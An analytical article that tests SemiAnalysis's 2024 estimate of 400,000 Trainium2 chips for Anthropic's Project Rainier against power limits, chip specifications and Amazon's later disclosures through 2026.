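# SemiAnalysis's estimates of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and of Project Rainier, the cluster built for Anthropic

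## Why outsiders had to estimate Amazon's AI chips

Trainium2 is the second generation of a chip that Amazon designs for training and running AI models. Amazon puts the chips in its own data centers, and customers of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rent time on them. On 3 December 2024, AWS announced in a press release that it was building Project Rainier, a very large cluster of these chips, for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon gave the size only as "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate of 400,000 the same day.

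Outsiders had to estimate the number of Trainium2 chips because Amazon rents them out instead of selling them. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from them every quarter, so outsiders can estimate how many it sold by dividing that revenue by the price. The research group Epoch AI does this in *Methodology*, the notes to its public database of chip sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also disclosed some totals, such as 4 million Hopper-generation chips for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. Amazon pays suppliers for Trainium2, installs the hardware and earns rent on it, but combines that rent with its other cloud revenue from storage, ordinary servers and time on Nvidia machines. Outsiders therefore have to track Amazon's suppliers, monitor its data centers, or wait for it to reveal relevant information.

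### The chip and the UltraServer

*Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), the SemiAnalysis article of 3 December, describes Trainium2 as drawing about 500 watts, with 96 gigabytes of fast memory and a rated speed of 667 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number in the calculation takes up 16 bits). The "chip" is strictly a package containing two pieces of computing silicon, called dies, and four stacks of memory.

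The distinction matters because people do sometimes count dies as chips. When Huang spoke in 2025 of 6 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, Epoch AI had to halve the figure to count packages, since each package contains two dies. Peter DeSantis, the AWS executive who presented Trainium2 at a keynote on 2 December 2024, likewise spoke of two Trainium chips side by side in one package, according to the transcript in *Think in Context*. Amazon's published counts and SemiAnalysis's, however, are of packages.

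A Trainium2 server has 16 chips in eight trays of two, plus a tray of ordinary processors, because a Trainium2 cannot run an operating system by itself. Four servers joined by fast cables make an UltraServer, whose 64 chips fill two racks and work as one machine. Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to use mainly UltraServers. On 3 December, AWS was offering the 16-chip server to all customers in one region, Ohio, and the UltraServer only in preview.

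Amazon rated the UltraServer at 83.2 petaflops in its press release, or 1.3 petaflops per chip (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is nearly double SemiAnalysis's figure of 667 trillion operations per second. Amazon did not state the precision, but it was evidently counting operations on 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones, and chips generally run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Dividing one company's total exaflops by another's chip speed without checking the precision can therefore give a chip count that is wrong by a factor of two.

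### Amazon's money and its main customer

In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion at once and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. In November 2024, Anthropic announced another $4 billion from Amazon, which brought the total to $8 billion and left Amazon a minority investor. Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner. Amazon said that month that Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, a related Amazon chip. By then, Anthropic's engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium and working on later generations of the chip with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit.

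Patel and colleagues wrote that the new $4 billion would in effect return to Amazon through Project Rainier, and that Trainium2 had no other major customer yet. Amazon did name others in its release, including the data company Databricks and the coding start-up poolside, but mostly described what they planned to do. Estimating how many Trainium2 chips existed therefore largely meant estimating what Amazon was building for Anthropic.

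### Who pays for a chip count

SemiAnalysis earns its money from such estimates. Dylan Patel, its chief executive and chief analyst, started the firm alone in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' profile of him, *Dylan Patel*. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said it had grown to 90 people, including many engineers and many former hedge fund employees. Patel wrote the Trainium2 article with his colleagues Daniel Nishball and Reyk Knuhtsen. The newsletter that published it now has more than 318,000 subscribers, and SemiAnalysis says it covers "the gap between what companies say and what the supply chain shows."

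The newsletter is the public part of SemiAnalysis's business. The firm also does consulting and sells datasets to institutions. One of these, the Accelerator Model, tracks AI chip shipments, prices, specifications and customers by quarter. An earlier product page, *Accelerator Industry Model*, already lists Trainium2 among the chips covered. The model's buyers are large cloud companies, chip companies and investors, and a newsletter subscription does not include it.

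SemiAnalysis' current product page, *Accelerator & HBM Model*, outlines the method. Analysts make two counts of the chips and reconcile them. One count starts from orders for manufacturing capacity (silicon wafers, packaging and memory) and works out how many units the suppliers could make. For example, each Trainium2 package needs four stacks of memory, so if memory makers had set aside 2 million stacks for it, Amazon could get at most 500,000 chips, however many wafers it had ordered. The other count tracks actual shipments. The method is sensible, but the estimates depend on the quality of the information going in, and only customers can inspect the result.

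Investors want these numbers because suppliers' revenue depends on them. Patel and colleagues put the cables and connectors in an UltraServer at nearly $1,000 per chip. If "hundreds of thousands" of chips means 200,000, the companies that make these parts would have sales of a little under $200 million; if it means 800,000, sales would be nearly $800 million. *Amazon announces new ‘Rainier’ AI compute cluster with Anthropic* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Amazon expected capital spending of $75 billion in 2024, much of it for AI data centers. Amazon's shareholders would like to know how much of that buys Amazon's own chips and how much still goes to Nvidia.

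SemiAnalysis is unusual in selling both to the companies it writes about and to people who trade their shares. *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (Brown, 2026), a profile for The Information, calls Patel a hybrid of media, tech and investing. According to its *Compliance Policies*, SemiAnalysis restricts its staff from trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities and issues no buy or sell ratings. The incentive most relevant to the Trainium2 article was simply to sell the firm's Accelerator Model. Patel and colleagues recommend it in their opening paragraph, and the 400,000 figure gave readers a free sample of its estimates.

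### From chips to computing power

AI researchers want the same counts for a different reason. The number of operations that go into training a model is, roughly,

operations = chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time.

A cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips, each rated at 667 trillion operations per second, would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the software achieved 40% of the rated speed. Doubling the number of chips would double the total if they still worked together as efficiently. AI companies seldom publish this total. The rated speed is public, and an outsider can make a fair guess at the efficiency and the length of a run, so the remaining unknown is the number of chips. Epoch AI collects chip counts because a company's stock of chips limits how much research it can do, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve.

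Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, but with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only if half the numbers in a fixed pattern are zeros. Without the shortcut the speed is half as high, as NVIDIA (2024) notes at the foot of another version of the datasheet, and this gives about 989 trillion. Hence

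989 ÷ 667 ≈ 1.5,

so it takes about one and a half Trainium2 chips to make one H100-equivalent, and 100,000 Trainium2 chips count as about 67,000 H100s. Epoch AI does the conversion at 8-bit precision, where the ratio is practically the same (1,979 against 1,300).

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the speeds listed on specification sheets. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that these speeds exceed what a chip achieves in practice. The shortfall may differ between Amazon's chips and Nvidia's. Arithmetic speed also isn't always the main limit on performance. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and Trainium2's memory bandwidth is much closer to the H100's, at 2.9 terabytes per second against about 3. For that kind of work, a Trainium2 is probably worth more than two-thirds of an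 H100.

### Five different counts

"How many Trainium2 chips are there?" can mean at least five things:

1. Chips produced: finished packages, wherever they are.
2. Chips delivered: those that have reached Amazon and are ready to install.
3. Chips in operation: those that have power and a network connection and are doing work.
4. Chips at one site: those on a single data center campus.
5. Chips used by one customer: those that work for Anthropic, say, on any campus.

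Chips are produced before they are delivered and delivered before they are switched on, sometimes months apart. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warned readers in September 2025 that their chart of surging Trainium2 volumes showed chips, and that the racks to hold them came later. Amazon had been having trouble with assembly. Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips, whether or not anyone has switched them on. When production is growing fast, the gaps between these counts are large. If production doubles every six months, a six-month delay between factory and data center means that half the chips made so far are not yet in use.

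A count of chips by site or by customer can refer to chips received or chips running. Site counts also differ from customer counts. In October 2025, Amazon expected Claude to be on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year, for training and everyday use. That figure was for one customer and does not give the size of any particular cluster. Announcements can also concern chips that do not exist yet, as Amazon's did in December 2024.

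### What Amazon announced

The first word came on the evening of 2 December, at DeSantis's keynote in Las Vegas, and AWS lists Project Rainier among the evening's announcements. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, told the audience that the next generation of Claude would train on a cluster with "hundreds of thousands" of Trainium2 chips. This meant "hundreds of dense exaflops", Brown said, over five times more than any cluster Anthropic had ever used. (An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and "dense" means without the sparsity shortcut.)

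The press release followed the next day. Amazon wrote that it and Anthropic were building the cluster out of UltraServers. It too put the number of chips in the "hundreds of thousands", and it promised "more than 5x" the exaflops used to train Anthropic's leading models of the time. Amazon also described the chips Anthropic would use as "over five times the size of their previous cluster". It expected Project Rainier, when complete, to be the largest AI cluster reported to date, but gave no completion date. Anthropic repeated the comparison with its current models in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), but added no figures.

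Read literally, "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and just under a million chips. At 16-bit precision, that is 133 to 667 exaflops, or about 135,000 to 674,000 H100-equivalents. Brown's "hundreds of dense exaflops" doesn't narrow this range. Reaching 200 exaflops takes 300,000 chips at 16 bits, but only about 154,000 at 8 bits, and Brown had just credited each chip with over a petaflop, which is true only at 8 bits.

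The factor of five is no more useful, because neither company gave the baseline figure. Their comparisons also varied. Brown compared Project Rainier with the largest cluster Anthropic had used. Amazon compared it in one place with the exaflops used to train the current models, and in another with the size of the previous cluster. "Size" could mean speed or number of chips, which are different measures if the older cluster's chips were faster or slower than Project Rainier's. "Exaflops used to train" could also mean either the speed of the machines or, loosely, the total work they did, which depends on how long they ran.

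Combining the two phrases doesn't give exact figures either. If Project Rainier was to have 200,000 chips, one-fifth of its rated speed would equal that of about 27,000 H100s. With nearly a million chips, one-fifth would equal 135,000 H100s. Both companies said "more than" five times, so Anthropic's earlier cluster could have been any size below those figures.

Albergotti, reporting for the news site Semafor on 3 December, noted that without a figure for Project Rainier's processing power, nobody could compare it with Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that was considered the world's largest. Gadi Hutt, a senior director at Amazon, told Albergotti that the company was spreading the chips over several locations and connecting them to act as a single computer. Even an exact count of the chips at one campus would therefore not have given the size of the cluster.

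## December 2024: the estimate of 400,000 chips, and whether its numbers fit together

Patel and colleagues wrote that one of the largest groups of Trainium2 chips would be in northern Indiana, where AWS was "currently deploying" 400,000 of them for Anthropic. AWS was building the campus near the town of New Carlisle. By their account, it had seven finished buildings, each with 65 megawatts (MW) of IT power (electricity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling), for a total of 455 MW. Another nine buildings of the same size would bring the campus to 1,040 MW. AWS also planned to put ordinary servers and a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there, alongside Project Rainier.

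The 400,000 is therefore the planned size of one customer's cluster, not the total number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had made or ordered. The phrase "one of the largest" implies that there were other clusters elsewhere. "Currently deploying" leaves unclear how many chips had reached Indiana by 3 December and when the last would arrive. At their rated speed, 400,000 Trainium2 chips equal about 270,000 H100s. If both this figure and Amazon's "more than 5x" are right, Anthropic's previous cluster was as fast as fewer than 54,000 H100s.

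Hutt, the Amazon director, told Semafor that the company was spreading the cluster over several locations, but Patel and colleagues put all 400,000 chips in Indiana. They may have had the right total but been wrong to place it all in Indiana, or they may have counted only the Indiana chips and left out those elsewhere.

### What the free text leaves out

The free part of the article does not give a total for Trainium2 shipments. On volumes, Patel and colleagues wrote only that their Accelerator Model had contained the unit volumes, costs and specifications for "close to a year". The last part of the article is for paying subscribers. Its introduction lists the cost of the parts in each type of server, the cost of networking, storage and power, and a comparison of 4,000-chip clusters from Amazon and Nvidia, but not shipment volumes. Those are in the Accelerator Model, which SemiAnalysis sells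 separately and which now also includes estimates of how many chips each major buyer has installed. Someone who paid only for the newsletter in 2024 therefore probably did not learn how many Trainium2 chips Amazon was getting.

SemiAnalysis also doesn't explain in the free text how it arrived at 400,000. It simply states the number in the opening paragraph, in a remark about Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and in the passage on Indiana. The number could have come from suppliers' orders, from the power available at the campus, or from someone who knew the plan, and these would not be equally good evidence. Orders for memory or packaging show how many chips Amazon can get in total, but an analyst would have to guess how many were for Anthropic. A person at Amazon or Anthropic might have known the planned size of the cluster exactly, but the plan could have changed later.

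Readers can check the figures around the estimate, but the 400,000 itself had no other public figure to compare it with. AWS's technical document *Trainium2 Architecture* lists the same 667 trillion operations per second and 2.9 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth as the article, and local news reports give the number of buildings. As late as July 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Amazon's Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025) still described the cluster as "hundreds of thousands" of chips.

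### Is there enough power?

Every chip needs electricity, so the power at a site limits how many it can run. Patel and colleagues estimated that an UltraServer draws 48 kilowatts (kW), or 24 kW for each of its two racks. For 64 chips, this gives

48,000 watts ÷ 64 = 750 watts per chip.

The chip itself accounts for about 500 watts. The rest goes to the ordinary processors, network cards, switches and other equipment in the racks. Hence

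400,000 × 750 watts = 300 MW,

which is about two-thirds of the 455 MW in the first seven buildings, or between four and five buildings' worth. The estimate passes, with 155 MW left for the other machines on the campus.

The 750 watts does not cover everything in the cluster. Patel and colleagues expected AWS to arrange the racks in groups of 16, with four more racks at the end of each group for network switches, management switches and other servers. The 400,000 chips would fill 12,500 racks, so there would be about 3,100 extra racks. If each extra rack drew as much power as a rack full of chips, which is probably an overestimate, the cluster would need 375 MW, which still fits. A cluster of separate 16-chip servers would also fit. Patel and colleagues put a rack of 32 chips in that design at 27 kW, which comes to about 340 MW for all 400,000 chips.

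The same arithmetic gives a ceiling:

| | First seven buildings | All sixteen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 455 MW | 1,040 MW |
| Most chips at 750 watts each | about 607,000 | about 1.39 million |
| Most chips if the extra racks draw full power | about 485,000 | about 1.11 million |

These ceilings assume that AWS puts nothing else in the buildings, so the true limits were lower. They still narrow Amazon's "hundreds of thousands" a little, because Project Rainier could not have had 700,000 or 900,000 chips if it had to fit into the first seven buildings. But 200,000, 400,000 or 450,000 chips would all have fitted, so the power figures show only that the estimate was possible. With all sixteen buildings, the limit is too loose to be of much use, since even the figure of nearly a million chips that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published in 2025 would need only about 750 MW.

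All this depends on the figure of 65 MW of IT power per building, which is also a SemiAnalysis estimate, from another of its paid products. The number of buildings is better supported. Inside INdiana Business' *Officials celebrate collaboration to bring Amazon data center to Indiana* described a campus of 16 data center "shells" of about 200,000 square feet each, which agrees with seven plus nine. The power per building can be checked more roughly. DataCenterNews later reported that the site, by then planned for 30 buildings, would ultimately draw 2.2 gigawatts, or about 73 MW per building. Patel and colleagues had assumed that the campus would draw 1.10 to 1.15 watts in total for every watt that reached the computers, so a building with 65 MW of IT power would draw 72 to 75 MW, which agrees well with the 73 MW.

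Epoch AI's readings may not be further confirmation of the 65 MW per building, because Epoch AI may have taken that figure from SemiAnalysis. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which tracks the campus by satellite, at one point put the campus's IT power at 910 MW, exactly 14 times 65 MW. Satellite images can show how many buildings have roofs and cooling equipment, but an estimate of the power used in each one usually has to come from another source, and Epoch AI lists "third-party reporting" among its inputs.

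The weakest statement Patel and colleagues made about the campus in their article of 3 December 2024 is that AWS had completed the first phase. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS breaks ground on $11bn data center campus in Indiana* reported that the official groundbreaking was on 30 September, although work had been going on for some time, and that the first four buildings should be complete by the end of the year. Inside INdiana Business also gave the number as four. According to DataCenterNews, seven were running within seven months of September, or by about April 2025. All seven shells may have been standing in December, but a shell needs electrical equipment, racks and chips before it can be used. Four buildings could have powered at most 347,000 Trainium2 chips, so the full 400,000 could not have been running in Indiana that winter.

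### 400,000 Trainium2 against 100,000 GB200

Patel and colleagues also wrote that 400,000 Trainium2 chips had less raw computing speed than "a 100k GB200 cluster", the kind they expected Anthropic's competitors to have. They concluded that Anthropic would have a hard time keeping up. Whether the speed comparison is correct depends on what counts as one GB200.

Nvidia uses the name for a "superchip", a module that combines one ordinary processor with two Blackwell GPUs (the chips that do the AI arithmetic). NVIDIA lists the superchip at 10 petaflops at 16-bit precision. This is another rating that assumes sparsity, so the speed without the shortcut is 5 petaflops, or 2.5 per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* gives the same 2.5 petaflops for Nvidia's B200, a single Blackwell GPU, against 0.667 for Trainium2. But people in the industry often say "100,000 GB200"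 when they mean 100,000 GPUs, which is half as much hardware. The totals come out as follows:

| | 400,000 Trainium2 | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | 100,000 GB200 superchips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (exaflops) | 267 | 250 | 500 |
| 8-bit speed (exaflops) | 520 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | 1.16 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Memory (petabytes) | 38 | 19 | 37 |

If "GB200" means a superchip, the claim is true, and Project Rainier would have had only a little over half the speed of its rivals. If it means a single GPU, the claim is false, though only by about 7%, and it is still false at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's GPUs would be clearly faster at 4-bit precision, which Trainium2 does not support, but the article's chip ratings are for 16 bits.

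Elsewhere in the article, Patel and colleagues say a GB200 has about 640 tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in an Nvidia chip, against 528 for an H100. That number fits one Blackwell GPU, since a pair would have about twice as many, so they were probably counting single GPUs in that passage. If they did the same in the comparison, they got it slightly wrong, but they may also have switched from one meaning to the other without noticing. Anthropic was getting a cluster about as fast as its competitors' if "GB200" meant a single GPU in the comparison, but only about half as fast if it meant a pair.

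The comparison is more favorable to Amazon on memory. Each Trainium2 reads 2.9 terabytes per second from its memory and each Blackwell GPU reads 8, so four Trainium2 chips have 45% more bandwidth than one GPU. They also have about twice as much memory. Compared with full superchips, the Trainium2 cluster has less bandwidth but about the same amount of memory.

Patel and colleagues describe this balance as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads from memory. They give 225.9 for Trainium2, though 667 divided by 2.9 is closer to 230, and 300 to 560 for the GB200, the H100 and one of Google's chips. A low number suits text generation and "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks and so load a lot of data for relatively little calculation. Patel and colleagues thought Amazon might have chosen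 well here.

### Doubts about training

Patel and colleagues were less impressed with Trainium2 as a training chip. They called it "not a proven 'training' chip" and expected most of the volume to go to inference, which means running finished models for users. Part of the reason was Amazon's record. The earlier chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia2, had poor networking and buggy software, and Amazon ended up using them for inference and for simpler jobs such as training models to detect credit card fraud. More than 80,000 of them powered a shopping assistant during Prime Day in 2024. Nobody had yet shown that Trainium2 could train a leading model. Apart from Anthropic, there was no major customer to try this, and they expected Databricks, the next largest outside customer, to use the chip for inference.

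Patel and colleagues also found the software lacking, although Anthropic's engineers could work around much of that by programming the chip directly. The article said that Amazon's software did not support all-to-all communication, in which every chip sends data to every other and which mixture-of-experts models need, but this was based on an outdated entry in a public list of software issues. After the article came out, AWS closed the entry and explained that it had supported all-to-all for a year, and the writers added a note saying so.

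Their most serious doubt concerned the network between UltraServers. Inside an UltraServer, a chip can send 640 gigabytes per second to its neighbors. To reach chips in other UltraServers, it has to use EFA, Amazon's general network for such clusters, at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, which is 25.6 times slower. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* confirms both speeds. Training uses this slower network constantly. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) explain in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, all the groups must combine their results (an "all-reduce") before any of them can go on, so one chip that runs 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the exchange of results, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a step takes nine seconds of calculation and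 one second of exchange, doubling the number of chips cuts the calculation to 4.5 seconds and the whole step to 5.5, so training runs about 1.8 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each further increase in chips helps less. Project Rainier would have 6,250 UltraServers to synchronize, whereas 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, in Nvidia's racks of 72, make about 1,400 groups.

This argument holds even if the comparison of raw speeds was slightly wrong. Two clusters with the same total speed on paper will not train a model equally fast if one divides the work among four times as many chips. But the article gives no measurement of how much speed Project Rainier would lose. That depends on the size of the model, how the engineers divide it among the chips, and how much of the data exchange can run while the chips calculate. Trainium2 has separate circuits for communication, so sending data does not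 take processing time away from the calculation, whereas on Nvidia's GPUs it does. Patel and colleagues considered Trainium2's design much cleaner.

They thought Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips work on their own for several steps and merge their results only occasionally. Leading models of the time, including Claude, were trained synchronously because asynchronous training had trouble settling on a good result with newer models. Pipeline parallelism is a less radical way to reduce the traffic. Engineers split the model's layers among groups of chips, and each group passes only its output to the next. A year later, in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball, Chu and colleagues (2025) wrote that AWS expected skilled customers such as Anthropic to use this method, and called it "absolutely necessary" for large-scale training, though painful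 to maintain and debug.

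## 2025 to early 2026: what Amazon disclosed, and how the estimate compares

SemiAnalysis raised its numbers before Amazon had published any. On 3 September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that AWS's largest campus for Anthropic would hold "just under a million Trainium2", more than twice the figure of 400,000 from December 2024. They did not name the campus, but it was presumably New Carlisle. This too was a planned number, since the sentence was in the future tense. They also counted three campuses in the final stages of construction, all for Anthropic's training, with a combined IT power of over 1.3 gigawatts (GW). At 750 watts per chip, that is enough for about 1.7 million Trainium2 chips, or 1.4 million if the extra racks for switches draw as much power as the full ones.

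The buildings looked finished in satellite images, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues doubted they were earning meaningful revenue yet, given Amazon's trouble with assembly. They expected the three campuses to add noticeably to AWS's sales by the end of 2025 and to lift its annual growth above 20%.

### Why a slower chip might suit Anthropic

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis doubted that Trainium2 was a good chip for training. Nine months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still called it "largely unproven" and rated it below Nvidia's chips on every specification they compared. But they now thought Anthropic might want it anyway for reinforcement learning.

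In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are ordinary text generation, so their speed often depends on memory bandwidth. A chip with cheap bandwidth can therefore be good value for this kind of training even if its arithmetic is slow.

One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs has about 3.75 times the computing speed of a Trainium2 but 2.76 times the memory bandwidth. If, for illustration, the Nvidia chip costs 3.25 times as much to own (including purchase, electricity and upkeep), a dollar buys about 15% more computing speed from Nvidia but about 18% more bandwidth from Amazon. In the article's own cost comparison, which came from another of SemiAnalysis's paid models, Nvidia was well ahead on cost per unit of training speed, while Trainium2 was "highly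 competitive" on cost per unit of bandwidth and per million tokens (pieces of text) generated.

Whether this makes Trainium2 a good choice depends on how Anthropic divides its computing, which outsiders cannot see. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Anthropic was pushing reinforcement learning harder than any other AI company, and pointed out that Anthropic's engineers had helped design the chip. Nvidia has the advantage for a company that uses most of its computing for pretraining, where a model learns from existing text in large blocks, because arithmetic matters more there. The slow network between UltraServers also matters less in reinforcement learning, because copies of a model can write their attempts without waiting for each other.

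In 2024, SemiAnalysis considered Trainium2's balance of speed and bandwidth an advantage for inference. By September 2025, text generation had become a large part of training, so the balance was an advantage there too.

### October 2025: Amazon's first count

On 29 October 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier was fully operational, with "nearly half a million Trainium2 chips" in multiple data centers in the United States. Amazon named St. Joseph County, Indiana, as one of the sites but did not say how many chips any site had. It also expected Claude to be on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. On an earnings call the next day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it was difficult to build "a cluster that has 500,000 plus chips going to 1 million", as quoted by PPC Land.

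Jassy's figure of a million chips referred to the future size of the cluster, while the million in the announcement covered every chip that would run Claude, whether or not it was in the cluster. The difference between "nearly half a million" and "500,000 plus" is too small to matter.

A third number in the announcement is probably a mistake. Amazon described Project Rainier as "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, each with 64 chips. But 500,000 chips would fill only about 7,800 UltraServers, and 20,000 UltraServers would hold 1.28 million chips, more than twice Amazon's own figure. Amazon may have meant the 16-chip servers, since 500,000 chips would fill about 31,000 of those.

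Amazon also wrote that its Trainium2 infrastructure was "70% larger" than any other AI computing platform in AWS history, without saying whether it was measuring chips, speed or power. It repeated, in nearly the same words it had used in December 2024, that the cluster gave Anthropic more than five times the computing power used to train its previous models. Half a million Trainium2 chips equal about 337,000 H100s, so the previous models would have been trained on the equivalent of under 67,000 H100s. The repeated wording would make sense if the plan had always been for about 500,000 chips, but "more than five times" would also still be true if the plan had grown.

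By April 2026, Amazon had changed the summary at the top of the announcement to read that Claude was "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips", while the text below still gave this as an expectation for the end of 2025. The edit doesn't show whether Amazon met that target on time. The first clearly dated confirmation came from Anthropic, which wrote on 20 April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

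### 2026: what "landed" means

Amazon (2026) first gave a total in its results of 5 February 2026: "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". It said Project Rainier had more than 500,000 chips and called it the world's largest AI cluster in operation.

"Landed" is not a standard term, and it could mean that the chips had arrived at Amazon's data centers or that they were already working. "Fully subscribed" doesn't settle which, since customers can reserve a chip before anyone switches it on. On 29 April, Amazon (2026) used the word again, reporting that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the past 12 months, over half of them Trainium. The same sentence mentions more than a million Nvidia GPUs "to be deployed" starting in 2026. If Amazon chose the two words deliberately, "landed" probably means delivered and "deployed" means put to use, but a press release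 is weak evidence for such a distinction. The safest reading of the 1.4 million is that Amazon had at least received the chips.

The April figure is a weak check on the February one. It implies that at least 1.05 million Trainium chips arrived within a year, which is compatible with a total of 1.4 million. But it includes Trainium3, the next generation, and leaves out any Trainium2 chips that arrived before the spring of 2025.

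The total was due to rise above 1.4 million. Under the agreement that Anthropic announced on 20 April, "significant" further Trainium2 capacity was to come online in the second quarter. The agreement covers up to 5 GW in all, and Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026. Anthropic didn't say how much of that would be Trainium2, so the figure can't be converted into a number of Trainium2 chips.

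Later statements are even harder to use. The highlights of Amazon's 30 July results (Amazon, 2026) list Trainium customers but don't include a count of Trainium2 chips. In October, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, but the figure includes Nvidia's chips.

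Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported from the amended November filing for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The April agreement covers several generations of Trainium as well as Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, so the $110 billion can't be converted into a number of Trainium2 chips.

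### Comparing like with like

| Date | Speaker | Number | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 400,000 | Chips AWS was deploying for Anthropic in Indiana |
| 3 September 2025 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | Just under 1 million | Chips planned for the largest campus |
| 29 October 2025 | Amazon | Nearly 500,000 | Project Rainier, across several data centers |
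| 29 October 2025 | Amazon | Over 1 million | Chips expected to run Claude by the end of 2025 |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy, quoted by PPC Land | Over 500,000, "going to 1 million" | The cluster, then and in future |
| 5 February 2026 | Amazon | 1.4 million | All Trainium2 chips "landed" |
| 5 February 2026 | Amazon | Over 500,000 | Project Rainier |
| 20 April 2026 | Anthropic | Over 1 million | Chips in use to train and serve Claude |

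The estimate looks most accurate as a figure for all of Project Rainier. Read that way, SemiAnalysis was wrong to place the whole cluster in Indiana, but its figure of 400,000 chips was about a fifth below Amazon's first count. That is close for an estimate published almost eleven months earlier, and Amazon may have added chips to the plan in the meantime.

But a reader with only Amazon's press release could have done as well by guessing. The midpoint of Amazon's range, 200,000 to just under a million, is 600,000, a fifth too high. The geometric mean, a more sensible guess for a range this wide, is about 447,000, 11% too low. That SemiAnalysis's estimate of 400,000 came close is therefore poor evidence that the firm knew more than Amazon had announced.

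Read as written, the estimate covers only Indiana and can't be tested against Amazon's numbers. Indiana could have had 400,000 of the nearly 500,000 chips, or 250,000. Amazon's count rules out only a figure above half a million for the Rainier chips there, and the only figures for the site itself are outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's.

SemiAnalysis's own later figure makes the estimate of 400,000 chips look low, if the largest campus is New Carlisle. But the two numbers may describe different stages of construction. The first seven buildings had enough power for at most about 600,000 chips, so a million would have needed some of the later buildings.

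The December 2024 article did not offer 400,000 as Anthropic's total, but readers could easily have taken it for one because the free text contained no other chip count for Anthropic. As a total, it was much too low, since Anthropic was using more than two and a half times as many chips by April 2026. The 400,000 figure is even less comparable with the 1.4 million chips landed, which include chips for every customer and for Amazon itself.

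Amazon has not confirmed the September 2025 figure. Five months after SemiAnalysis predicted nearly a million chips on one campus, Amazon put the whole cluster at a little over half that. The campus may not have been full yet. It's also possible that Amazon uses the name "Project Rainier" only for the cluster it switched on in 2025 and counts later buildings separately. Patel and colleagues used the name more broadly in December 2025, for a construction program of several gigawatts that includes new campuses for Trainium3. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that "many" of Anthropic's million-plus chips were in Project Rainier, which suggests that the rest were elsewhere. Jassy gave no date in October for "going to 1 million," so the cluster could still reach that size.

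### The article's other forecasts

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis expected most Trainium2 chips to go to inference. This was probably right, though neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the split. Amazon reported in February 2026 that Trainium2 ran most of the inference on Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use ready-made models, but Bedrock might use only a small share of the chips. Project Rainier provides better evidence. Amazon described it in February as training Claude, and it had only a little over a third of the 1.4 million chips. If the other 900,000 or so were running, inference is their most likely use. Patel and colleagues added that most of the chips were going into 64-chip UltraServers because Anthropic's models needed units of that size for inference.

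The doubt behind that forecast has proved less justified, because Anthropic does train Claude on Trainium2 at a very large scale. There is no public information on how efficiently it does so, or on how the work is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

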